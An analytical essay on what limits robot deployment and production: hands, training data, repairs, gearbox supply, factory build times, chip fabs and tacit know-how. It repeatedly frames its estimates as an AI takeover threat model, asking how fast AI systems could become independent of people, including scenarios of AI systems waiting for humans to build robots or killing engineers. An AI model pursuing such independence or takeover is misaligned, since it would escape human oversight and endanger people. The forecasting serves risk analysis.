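Roboticists disagree about what is holding robots back, and the answer affects how quickly progress in AI could lead to robots doing more physical work. If robots lack good control, better AI is most of what they need, but if they lack good hands or the right data, a very capable AI system might still have to wait for years of engineering.

Rodney Brooks has been building robots since the 1970s, and his companies have produced the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots. In September 2025 he argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data. Figure and Tesla want their robots to learn from videos of people using their hands, the way language models learned from text. However, language models and speech recognition had a head start. Telephone engineers, for example, had spent much of the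 20th century working out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Nobody has done this for touch, and there is no standard way to record, store or replay it.

Brooks thinks that touch is essential to dexterity. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors in its hairless skin, including around 1,000 at each fingertip, and the muscles also sense force. He describes an experiment in which a woman took a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. When her fingertips were numbed, she dropped matches and took four times as long. A video of her hands would not capture the sensations that guided her movements. Industry still mostly uses grippers with two parallel fingers or suction cups. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for factory work.

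Goldberg is more concerned about the amount of data. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything that goes into a large model of text and images, while the largest set of robot data in 2025 amounted to about one year. He doesn't think simulations or online videos are good enough substitutes. Simulations work well for walking and flying but are unreliable for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but computers can't yet recover exact finger movements from it. Goldberg still expects general-purpose robots eventually. He proposes using a lot of conventional engineering to put robots to work on narrow jobs and having them collect data as they work. Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of data in four years.

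The amount of data has grown quickly since then. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used more than 100,000 hours of recorded movements, or about 11 years. Generalist AI's *GEN-1*, from April 2026, used half a million hours, or 57 years. The Robot Report explains that the company collected most of this by giving people cheap wearable devices that recorded what they did, and that it trained the base model without any robot data. 100,000 years is still about 1,750 times as much, though nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models did. The gap would close quickly once there were many robots, since 100,000 of them working around the clock would record 100,000 years of data in one year. But they would already have to be doing varied work, because ten thousand years of welding the same joint would be of little use.

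Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, thinks that hardware is not the bottleneck. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) points to what machines can do when a person controls them. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and others have built structures under water and performed surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers operated by a cable. If a human mind can do skilled work with such simple equipment, an AI system with equal abilities should be able to as well. It could also have tools attached directly to its arms, so it wouldn't need fingers to grip them. Cotra also leans towards control as the main problem, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars, but she would like to know whether a really good robot hand is beyond current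 engineering or merely unprofitable.

The Siemens trial is a rare direct test of this question, because people and a model controlled the same arms and grippers. The people succeeded, and Zhu and colleagues discarded fewer than 5% of their demonstrations as faulty. The model failed too often with the same grippers, which supports Binder. But the operators could not use every technique of someone packing by hand, who shakes the bag to settle its contents and curls it to fit the space. The team dropped both movements because they were too hard to do consistently by remote control. Many of the model's failures also came from cameras that had a poor view of the bag. Either a sense of touch or another camera might have helped with those.

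Brooks's own example also gives some support to Binder's view. The woman with numb fingertips still lit the match, though it took her four times as long and she had feeling in the rest of her hand. Some of the household chores that Brooks and a colleague regard as a fair test of humanoids support Binder's view too. eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* reports that Physical Intelligence has since tried several chores of this kind. Its robots turned a small key in a lock, washed a greasy frying pan and opened a thin plastic bag, all without human control according to the company. They couldn't turn a shirt sleeve the right way out because the gripper was too wide.

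Binder's argument depends on an AI system that can control a machine as well as a person can, and today's robot models are nowhere near that. Brooks is mostly predicting what current training methods will achieve, so both of them could be right. If robot control improves before robot hands do, robots will probably be able to do most factory work, though slowly, but not all of it. Slowness would matter less to AI systems trying to become independent of people than to a company competing with human workers. But the AI systems would still need four times as many robots for the same output if each robot worked at a quarter of the speed.

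### Breakdowns and repairs

Even robots with good hands and good control would break, and someone would have to fix them, a problem Lee emphasises in his debate with Cotra. A human body can work for 20 or 30 years and heals minor injuries such as a cut finger, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

Lee's main example is Starship's sidewalk delivery robot, a much simpler machine than a humanoid. It is a wheeled box that delivers meals at four miles an hour. Lee saw the robots on a university campus six years before the debate and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere, although he doesn't think they needed any major breakthrough. He doesn't know exactly why, but he guesses that the causes are the engineering needed to make them more reliable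 and easier to repair, the human labour of maintaining them, and thin profits. Of these, only the profits would be irrelevant to AI systems that wanted robots for their own purposes.

It is possible to work out roughly how much an unreliable robot costs an industry in which robots repair each other. Let *M* be the mean time between failures, in working hours. Let *R* be the hours of robot labour that a repair takes, and *D* the hours that the broken robot is out of service. For every 100 robots that are running, 100 × *R*/*M* are busy with repairs, and another 100 × *D*/*M* are waiting or under repair. The share of the whole fleet that is left for other work is

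share = (1 − *R*/*M*) / (1 + *D*/*M*)

Lee imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out and it has to go back to the factory. A week of continuous work is 168 hours. The repair times below are assumptions:

| Hours between failures (*M*) | Hours of repair work (*R*) | Hours out of service (*D*) | Share left for other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 168 | 92% |
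| 168 | 10 | 10 | 89% |
| 168 | 40 | 40 | 62% |
| 168 | 10 | 168 | 47% |
| 24 | 10 | 10 | 41% |

Weekly failures are tolerable if another robot can make the repair on the spot in ten hours. If the robot has to go away for a week for the same repair, more than half of the fleet is tied up, nearly all of it waiting. If a repair takes as many hours of work as a robot can do between failures, the robots can do nothing except repair each other.

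The formula leaves out spare parts. A robot that wears out one motor a week needs 52 replacements a year. If a humanoid has about 30 motors, keeping one running for a year at that rate would take more motors than building a new one. For the 96% factory, replacement parts are a second demand on the same supply, and this demand grows with the number of robots at work.

It also assumes that robots can do the repairs, which are among the hardest jobs to automate. One broken robot may have a worn gear and another a loose wire, so the repairer has to diagnose the fault before fixing it. The closest published result is GEN-1's servicing of vacuum cleaners, where the task was the same every time. Figure has said that the forearm failed more than any other part of its humanoids at BMW, and a forearm is cramped and full of motors and wiring.

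Designers could make robots much easier to repair. If a robot's whole arm were attached with a few bolts, another robot could swap it in minutes and send the broken one to a workshop, where dedicated machines would test and rebuild it. *D* would then be close to zero for the robot, though this would require a stock of spare arms. Makers can redesign their robots this way, but the pumps, cranes, furnaces and machine tools already in the world's factories were built for human mechanics, and many of them will be in use for decades.

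## How fast robots could be manufactured

An industry run by robots would need many of them, plus replacements for those that wear out. If each robot lasts three years, a plant that makes a million a year can sustain a fleet of at most three million.

The most detailed estimate of how quickly production could grow comes from Epoch AI. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so that demand is almost unlimited, and ask how many the world could then make. They start with output in 2025 and its doubling time since 2022:

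| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |

The six-month doubling time for humanoids is a poor basis for forecasting, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. In addition, most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity, since the robots can't yet do much useful work. If the trend continued, the world would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, a figure that Denain and Rivière call much more speculative than their others. They trust the trend for quadrupeds more, because it starts from a larger base and buyers use the robots for inspection and security.

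### Output and prices in 2026

Production has grown since then, but counts of humanoids differ by a factor of two. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares three counts for the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 worldwide, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, and a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao Yifan, 2026) reports another industry body's count of more than 40,000 from China. Counterpoint's total is almost four times its total a year earlier, which again means doubling about every six months. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the whole year, according to *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (The Standard, 2026).

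The largest maker, the Chinese company AgiBot, shows no such growth within the year. Its output held steady at about 5,000 robots a quarter from late March to September. It built its 10,000th robot in late March, according to IBTimes Australia's *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026), and its 15,000th on 28 June, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026). Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts the total at 20,000 by September.

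Other companies are growing faster, partly by selling much simpler machines. Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that PrimeBOT went from its 5,000th robot to its 10,000th in two weeks this autumn. These consumer robots for homes, shops and schools start at about $3,000, while Unitree's G1 costs $13,500. UBTECH, which makes full-size humanoids for factories, sold 1,079 of them in 2025 for about 820 million yuan including services, or roughly $110,000 each. Humanoid statistics therefore cover everything from talking companions to industrial machines, and an industry without people would mostly need industrial machines.

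American companies plan to make far more humanoid robots than they do now. Figure, Agility Robotics and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500 in 2025, according to *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (People's Daily Online, 2026). Figure now aims to make 12,000 a year, and Boston Dynamics 30,000. Tesla has the highest target. In October 2026 it began early production of Optimus in Fremont, California, on a line with a planned capacity of a million a year, or about 20,000 a week. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expects to need at least a year to reach that rate. Tesla's nearer target is 1,000 a week, according to *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up* (Schurman, 2026).

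### What wartime production suggests

To see how much a leap in demand could speed things up, Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a war forced factories to make far more of a complex product. For each case, they compared how much output grew per year before and after the shock. A multiplier of 2 means that output doubles in a year. The last column divides the second multiplier by the first:

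| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
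| American and European artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière take a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 from the most comparable cases, leaving out the highest and lowest. Rubber production grew fastest, but it started from almost nothing, and the industry took four years to build even with wartime urgency and government money. The drones have the lowest speed-up in the table, but their production began in small workshops and reached more than two million a year, which shows that a simple product can be made without purpose-built plants.

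A speed-up multiplies a product's existing yearly growth factor. Output of quadruped robots doubles every ten months, so it grows by a factor of about 2.3 each year. A speed-up of 2.2 would raise that factor to about 5, and output would double every five months.

For humanoids, the report imagines that the leap in ability comes at the end of 2027. By then, it assumes, growth has slowed to one doubling every nine months (a yearly multiplier of 2.5) and output has reached about 200,000 a year. The speed-up would raise the multiplier to between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years, yearly output would be between

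200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million

and

200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million

Denain and Rivière estimate that roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year could be made by the end of 2030. They don't know whether wars make this estimate too high or too low. A robot that could replace most manual labour would be worth more than anything in the table, so companies would have stronger reasons to solve every problem quickly. But a government at war can order a car company to make tanks.

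### Factories

Denain and Rivière also looked at what it takes to build robots, because you can't tell from past growth rates what would run out first. A new plant usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China and could take 6 to 9 months with no limit on spending. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, but a company can convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months.

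Tesla's Fremont plant has since provided a test of that last figure. The last Model S and Model X cars left the line in early May 2026, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026), and by late October the same space was producing robots, so the conversion took less than six months. But Tesla will need at least twice as long again to reach full speed, so opening a plant accounts for only part of the delay. A Russian news report, *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), mentions two obstacles: Tesla still has about 10,000 components and production details to work through, and China limits exports of the rare-earth magnets that electric motors use.

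The number of plants needed is less daunting. Agility Robotics aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year in a 70,000-square-foot factory. Denain and Rivière assume it will make 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots a year per square foot, while car plants make about 0.1 cars a year per square foot. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take around 110 million square feet, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build these factories, and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

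### Gearboxes and other parts

Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are so plentiful that robot makers could easily buy ten times as many. The scarcest component is the reducer, the precision gearbox between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force. The reducer lowers the speed and increases the force so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg.

The humanoid in Epoch AI's calculation has fairly simple hands and needs three types of reducer: 6 planetary ones for joints that carry a lot of weight, 4 cycloidal ones for joints such as the elbows, and 12 strain wave ones for tight spaces such as the wrists. The world makes about 3 million, 2 million and 12 million of these a year. The type that runs out first sets the limit:

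humanoids per year = the smallest of 3 million / 6, 2 million / 4 and 12 million / 12 = 500,000

This is about 30 times 2025 output. It assumes every reducer in the world goes into a humanoid. Makers of robotic arms and other machines would still want reducers, so the practical limit is lower.

Dexterous hands would further reduce the number of robots that could be built. By Denain and Rivière's count, each hand of Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motors and other devices that produce movement). They think such hands could triple the number of reducers per robot, from 22 to 66. If all 44 extra reducers were strain wave reducers, because fingers have little room, each robot would need 56 of that type, and the world's 12 million would be enough for only about 214,000 robots. Finger gearboxes are also much smaller than usual, so existing suppliers may not be able to make enough.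 Robots with simple two-fingered grippers avoid this problem and can still do a lot of factory work.

If each Optimus needed six planetary reducers, like the robot in the calculation, Tesla's plan to build a million a year would require 6 million reducers annually, twice what the world now produces. Tesla is designing custom gears, but according to Lambert, its engineers are still concerned about their reliability.

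With enough reducers, makers would soon run short of something else. The table gives the number of humanoids that today's supply of each part would allow, and how much that supply would have to grow for ten million humanoids a year:

| Component | Humanoids a year from today's supply | Growth needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 10 times |
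| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| High-resolution encoders (which measure a joint's position) | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 7 times |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 3 times |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2 times |

The figures below the reducers are probably too low, because there is little public data on global production of these parts. Suppliers can also expand. Reducers must be accurate to within micrometres, but making them doesn't require the clean rooms or nanometre precision of a chip plant, and Chinese companies are investing heavily. Denain and Rivière think four times today's output is a reasonable minimum for 2030, and that 10 to 30 times is plausible if demand surges. Thirty times today's output would be enough for 15 million humanoids a year.

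### From the end of 2027 to the end of 2030

Plants and parts would both take time, so manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving only about two years of full-speed growth. Denain and Rivière conclude that by the end of 2030 the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They think 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on schedule. More than 15 million would take unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands. These estimates are lower than the 10 to 30 million from the wartime comparison, but they are more credible because they account for the delay before new plants open.

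Other robots could be manufactured faster. Denain and Rivière's central estimate for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million a year, and they consider 100 to 200 million drones achievable. But both would need considerable redesign to do work that requires hands.

All this depends on the leap in ability, which the report assumes but does not predict. Smart Analytics Global forecasts 500,000 humanoids in 2030, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026). Politics could also slow production. In late July 2026, the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids, quadrupeds and related parts, which cuts American companies off from some of the cheapest suppliers.

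The report also assumes that human managers, engineers and workers run everything. It therefore applies to a world in which people willingly build more robots, including one in which AI systems planning a takeover wait while people build them. It doesn't estimate what AI systems could build after people stopped cooperating.

It also does not model robots that build robots, which Denain and Rivière expect to matter after the first few waves of production. Final assembly would probably be among the easier stages to staff with robots. If each robot does a quarter of a person's work (the low end of the range in the previous section), 480,000 robots could replace all 120,000 workers in plants that make ten million robots a year. Those plants would make 480,000 robots in under three weeks. Robots would also have to replace the far larger number of people who work in the mines, steelworks and component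 factories that supply the plants.

Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’* reports UBTECH's claim that robots are building robots at its new factory in Liuzhou, in southern China. The company's humanoids unload pallets, load machines and carry materials. Final assembly relies on robotic arms, driverless vehicles and powered lifting aids of the kind that normally assist a human worker. The plant can finish a robot every ten minutes. At that pace, it would reach its annual capacity of 10,000 in about 1,700 hours, or roughly one shift a day for a year. If it ran around the clock with enough parts, it could produce more than 50,000 a year. Robot workers don't need sleep, so they could raise output considerably before anyone built another factory.

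### The learning curve

Robots should also become cheaper as companies make more of them. In many industries, the cost of each unit falls by a similar percentage every time output doubles, a pattern called a learning curve. Engineers usually measure it in cumulative output, but when production grows exponentially, yearly output doubles at about the same pace. If the cost starts at *C* and falls by a fraction *r* with each doubling, then after *n* doublings

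cost = *C* × (1 − *r*)^*n*

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd starts with a humanoid that costs $100,000 and assumes that each doubling of output cuts the cost by 20%, as it did for solar energy. Ten doublings, or about a thousand times the output, bring the cost to $100,000 × 0.8^10 ≈ $10,700. Todd thinks the cost could eventually fall to a few thousand dollars, because a humanoid contains about a tenth as much material as a car.

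The projected cost is extremely sensitive to the learning rate. Todd mentions estimates from other industries of between 5% and 40% per doubling of output. After ten doublings, the robot would still cost $60,000 at a 5% rate, but $600 at 40%. Recent prices fit his middle value of 20% fairly well. Forethought cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs fell by 40% in a year, and a 20% learning rate would predict a fall of 36% if output doubled twice in that year.

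Todd calculates that a $10,000 robot working nonstop for three years costs about 40 cents an hour, and he doubles this to cover maintenance. A commenter on his post thinks he greatly underestimates maintenance. A car that ran 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, about 22 times as far as the average American car. By that comparison, a robot's upkeep would cost 220% of its purchase price every year, or about $2.50 an hour. This would still be far below wages in a rich country. But AI systems with no one to pay would still need the labour and materials that the price represents. At the commenter's rate, maintaining one robot for three years would take as much labour and materials as building more than six new ones.

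### A billion robots within a year

Todd's post also gives a much larger estimate than Epoch AI's. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. If each weighs 1,500 kilograms, and factories could turn half that mass into 80-kilogram robots, they could make about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the conversion could take less than five years. One reader objected that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. Car plants depend on networks of nearby suppliers, and robots contain many more precise joints than cars do, so the reader expected scaling up to take 20 years.

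Epoch AI's figures support the objection. Making a billion humanoids a year would take about 2,000 times today's supply of planetary reducers, and car suppliers make nowhere near that many. Floor space is also too limited. At 0.1 cars per square foot a year, the world's car plants cover about 900 million square feet, which is enough to make about 80 million humanoids a year at 0.09 robots per square foot. Todd's estimate by weight is ten times higher because he assumes that a kilogram of robot is about as easy to assemble as a kilogram of car.

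Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, went further in the discussion thread on Todd's post, *How quickly could robots scale up*. He guessed that people alone could reach production of a billion robots a year in about five years if they treated the effort like a world war. He expected it to take about one year if a superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work) directed the whole process and governments waived their rules. He called these "wild guesses" and was picturing basic robots that might wear out after a year.

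Suppose the superintelligence arrives when the world makes 200,000 humanoids a year. To reach a billion a year within 12 months, output would have to grow 5,000-fold. That is a little over 12 doublings, or one every 30 days. Synthetic rubber, which grew fastest in the wartime table, doubled its output every five and a half months on average. If each factory took six to nine months to build, as in China, there would be time for at most two rounds of construction. Each round would have to multiply output by about 70, and the new plants would have to reach full speed immediately.

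A superintelligence could get around some of these limits. It could design a robot without precision reducers, the part with the worst shortage in Epoch AI's table. Kokotajlo points out that hobbyists build good mechanical hands at home, which suggests that robots with hands could make more hands without waiting for new production lines. Batteries might be less of an obstacle than another commenter feared. If each robot had a 2-kilowatt-hour battery, a billion robots a year would need 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries, about as much as the world's battery makers produce now. The commenter thought that many robots would take ten times the world's lithium production.

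But even with better designs, a superintelligence would still have to build the factories, the machines inside them and the suppliers' factories, and then get all of them working together. To finish within one year, it would have to do each of these many times faster than anyone has done it, starting almost immediately. Todd guesses that it could make the process two to ten times faster than history suggests. Doubling every year from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years, so his guess would reduce this to between two and nine. Without superintelligence, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots (Cotra and Lee).

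AI systems might need far fewer than a billion robots to become independent of people. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. Replacing 30 million people with robots that each did half a person's work would take 60 million robots. If factories made ten million robots a year, the top of Epoch AI's plausible range for 2030, and each robot lasted three years, the fleet would level off at 30 million. Reaching 60 million would require either doubling production to 20 million a year or making robots that lasted six years.

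## Chips, machine tools and undocumented know-how

Every robot also needs a computer to control it, either in its body or in a data centre. Advanced chips are the hardest part of the production loop to close. The machines that make them took decades to develop, some come from a single company, and few people know how to run them. AI systems that could build everything else would still have to get their chips from people, and the supply of chips would limit their growth, as with any other imported part.

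### From quartz to a finished processor

Chemical plants turn quartz into silicon and purify it until fewer than one atom in a billion is an impurity. A machine melts the silicon and slowly pulls out a single large crystal, which saws cut into wafers 30 centimetres across. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, supply wafers to TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes about 92% of the most advanced AI chips, according to The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous online book.

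In the fab, each wafer goes through the same cycle dozens of times. One machine coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating. Other machines use the pattern as a stencil while they etch the surface, add metal or insulation, or fire atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts. Each layer's pattern comes from a mask, a plate on which an electron beam has drawn the pattern in fine detail. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks. The gases, acids and solvents used to make it must be extremely pure, because a trace of the wrong metal can ruin the chip.

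Making an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025). A wafer takes about three months to go through them, according to You On AI's *The Semiconductor Chokepoint*. Even if each step worked 99.9% of the time, only 37% of wafers would come through 1,000 steps unharmed (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). For 90% to come through, each step would have to work 99.99% of the time.

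The processor then needs memory. TSMC cuts up the wafer and mounts each good processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, on a layer of silicon whose very fine wiring carries data between them. TSMC calls this packaging CoWoS. In June 2026, Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* described CoWoS capacity as a main limit on AI hardware, along with memory and the layered boards that the finished package sits on. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make the memory in their own fabs. They need the newest lithography machines for only some of the circuits and use an older type for the memory cells, as Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV’s Future Looks Even Brighter* explains.

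### The only maker of EUV machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns. They use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). A laser hits tens of thousands of tiny droplets of molten tin every second, turning each into a plasma that emits this light. Air and glass would absorb it, so the machine operates in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors direct the light onto the mask, which is itself a mirror, and project a smaller version of its pattern onto the wafer. A current machine costs about $180 million and can print details 13 nanometres across, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

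ASML buys about 80% of what goes into its machines from other companies, based on figures in its *Annual Report 2025*. It has 5,100 suppliers, but many parts come from only one of them. The German company TRUMPF makes the laser, the newest version of which has more than 450,000 parts and weighs over 20 tonnes (TRUMPF, 2025). Zeiss, also German, makes all the optics, and ASML acknowledges that it can't build more machines than Zeiss can supply with mirrors.

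Only two sites, both in Germany, can make these optics. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026) reports that Zeiss began expanding one of them in 2022 and moved staff into the first new building in 2026. The mirrors for ASML's latest model, which prints even finer patterns, weigh several hundred kilograms each and take months to machine. To check them, Zeiss had to build a vacuum chamber that has more than 100,000 parts and weighs more than 150 tonnes. An industry that made its own chips would need to make such chambers too.

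ASML's standard EUV machines, which it calls low-NA, account for nearly all of its EUV output. (NA stands for numerical aperture, which determines how fine a pattern the optics can print.) The figures for 2025 and 2028 come from Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), and the others follow from what ASML (2026) announced in July:

| Year | Low-NA EUV machines |
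|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 shipped |
| 2026 | about 65 planned |
| 2027 | about 85 planned |
| 2028 | about 110, if ASML goes ahead with a second increase |

Growth of 30% a year means one doubling every 2.6 years, while the output of humanoid robots has recently doubled about every six months. ASML's faster models help a little. One due in early 2027 will process up to 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, but ASML still expects demand to exceed its output in 2027 and 2028. An analyst quoted in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (LaPedus, 2026) thinks TSMC will get 38 machines in 2027 and could use about 45. *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026) reports that customers wait more than a year for delivery after ordering.

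Part of this slowness is commercial. Chip companies go through booms and slumps, and ASML warns its investors that it could end up with factories it doesn't need. AI systems that were sure they needed the machines could expand earlier and further. ASML is cutting the time to build each machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, so the process had some slack. But the mirrors still take months, even though ASML has already lent Zeiss nearly €2 billion.

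### Building and running a fab

A fab takes much longer to build than a robot factory. TSMC wants to cut construction to two years, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nd Arizona Fab Reportedly to Install 3nm Gear in 3Q26* (2025). Once the machines are installed, engineers can take up to another year to get the production lines working properly, or longer for the most advanced chips. So about three years from groundbreaking to full production is a good result today. TSMC chose its first Arizona site in 2020 and started production there at the end of 2024. The second fab there should reach volume production in the second half of 2027 and the third by 2030, according to TSMC's job advertisement *YED*.

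In a modern fab, vehicles on overhead rails take sealed boxes of wafers from machine to machine, robot arms load them, and software routes them and adjusts the machines' settings between batches. Cotra and Lee discuss this briefly in their debate, and Lee assumes that most of the routine work is already automated. People still install the machines, repair them at all hours and work out why chips are failing. TSMC's job advertisement is for an engineer in the department that tracks down defects and improves inspection. ASML employs about 10,000 people worldwide who work around the clock to keep its machines running at customers' sites.

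A fab employs fairly few people. TSMC expects its first three Arizona fabs to create 6,000 direct jobs, or about 2,000 each. If robots could do repairs at all, supplying a few thousand of them to each fab would be easy compared with supplying the tens of millions that the rest of the supply chain might need. Teaching the robots what those 2,000 people know would be harder.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

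Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving behind all the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the fabs working again. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem. This is tacit knowledge, which skilled workers have but nobody has written down. AI Impacts adds that good robot hands wouldn't solve this, since most people have good hands and still can't do these jobs.

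One of Cotra's two replies is that AI systems will already know how to do the work, because companies will have trained them on it. TSMC can't keep up with demand for AI chips, so automating whatever limits production would make a lot of money. Lee isn't sure it would, because a fab might not run much faster without people, in which case the owner would save only their salaries. Cotra answers that the main gain would come from building and staffing more fabs, and Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable. Collier points out that the incentive to automate is weaker further up the supply chain, which includes many thousands of obscure components. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of those.

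Her other reply is that AI systems may become such good learners that they don't need this training. They could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. This would be slow in a fab. If a fault shows up only in finished chips, each attempt to fix it takes three months, so 20 such faults in a row would take five years. Engineers save time by testing a few steps at a time and running many experiments at once, and AI systems could do the same. A trained model could also be copied to every fab, whereas every new engineer needs training. But machines and sites differ, so some of what a model learned in one fab would be wrong in the next.

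TSMC's move to Arizona is the best available test of how easily this know-how can be transferred. In 2021 the company sent American engineers to Taiwan for 18 months of training, according to Wccftech. Two years later, it still couldn't find enough people with the skills to build and equip the plant. Fortune (2023) reports that it postponed production and was negotiating visas for about 500 Taiwanese engineers. More than 1,000 eventually went to Arizona on three-year postings, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026).

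By October 2024, a larger share of the chips made at TSMC's Arizona plant worked than of those made in Taiwan, according to Fortune's *TSMC’s Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024). In May 2026 a Taiwanese official said that mass production had succeeded on the first try. But TSMC is again sending American engineers to Taiwan to learn how to make the next two generations of chips. None of the packaging had moved to Arizona by May 2026, and Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026) notes that the wafers were still being flown back to Taiwan for it.

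In Arizona, TSMC moved this knowledge to a new continent and a largely new workforce within about four years, so it seems less mysterious than Lee suggests. But TSMC did this by sending people who had the knowledge, and in Lee's scenario there is nobody to send. This supports Cotra's first reply more than her second. AI systems might learn most of what they needed by working alongside willing engineers for a few years. If they killed or alienated those engineers first, they would have to rediscover the knowledge themselves, which nobody has tried to do with a modern fab.

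### Machine tools

Machine tools, which cut and grind metal, pose a milder version of the same problem. Factories use them to make reducers, bearings, engine parts and other machine tools. It is hard to make a part more accurate than the screws and slides of the tool that cuts it. Companies in Japan, Germany and Switzerland make most of the very precise machine tools. On some of these tools, skilled workers still scrape the sliding surfaces flat by hand, a few micrometres at a time.

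Toolmakers can also achieve precision without a precise machine. In the 19th century, they made flat surfaces by comparing three rough metal plates in pairs and scraping off the high spots. Two plates can fit together perfectly when one bulges and the other is hollow, but three plates can all fit one another only if all are flat. With flat surfaces, a toolmaker can make straight edges and accurate slides, and eventually accurate machines.

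AI systems would probably find this gap easier to close than the one in chipmaking. Tolerances are measured in micrometres instead of nanometres, many companies can make good tools, and a well-maintained tool lasts for decades. AI systems that took over today's industry would therefore have a long time to learn toolmaking before the existing tools wore out.

### Computing for 100 million robots

How much chip production a robot workforce would need depends mostly on how much computing each robot needs, which is very uncertain. In a model of a fully automated economy, Binder assumes one petaflop per second (PFLOP/s), or a million billion calculations a second, for each robot at work. The figure comes from a 2020 report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, who thought this was probably enough to match the human brain but gave a plausible range that spans a factor of 10,000. Binder puts the computing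 in data centres, on servers with eight chips that together provide 30 PFLOP/s and use about 12 kilowatts. If *N* robots work at the same time and each needs *F* PFLOP/s,

chips = 8 × *N* × *F* / 30

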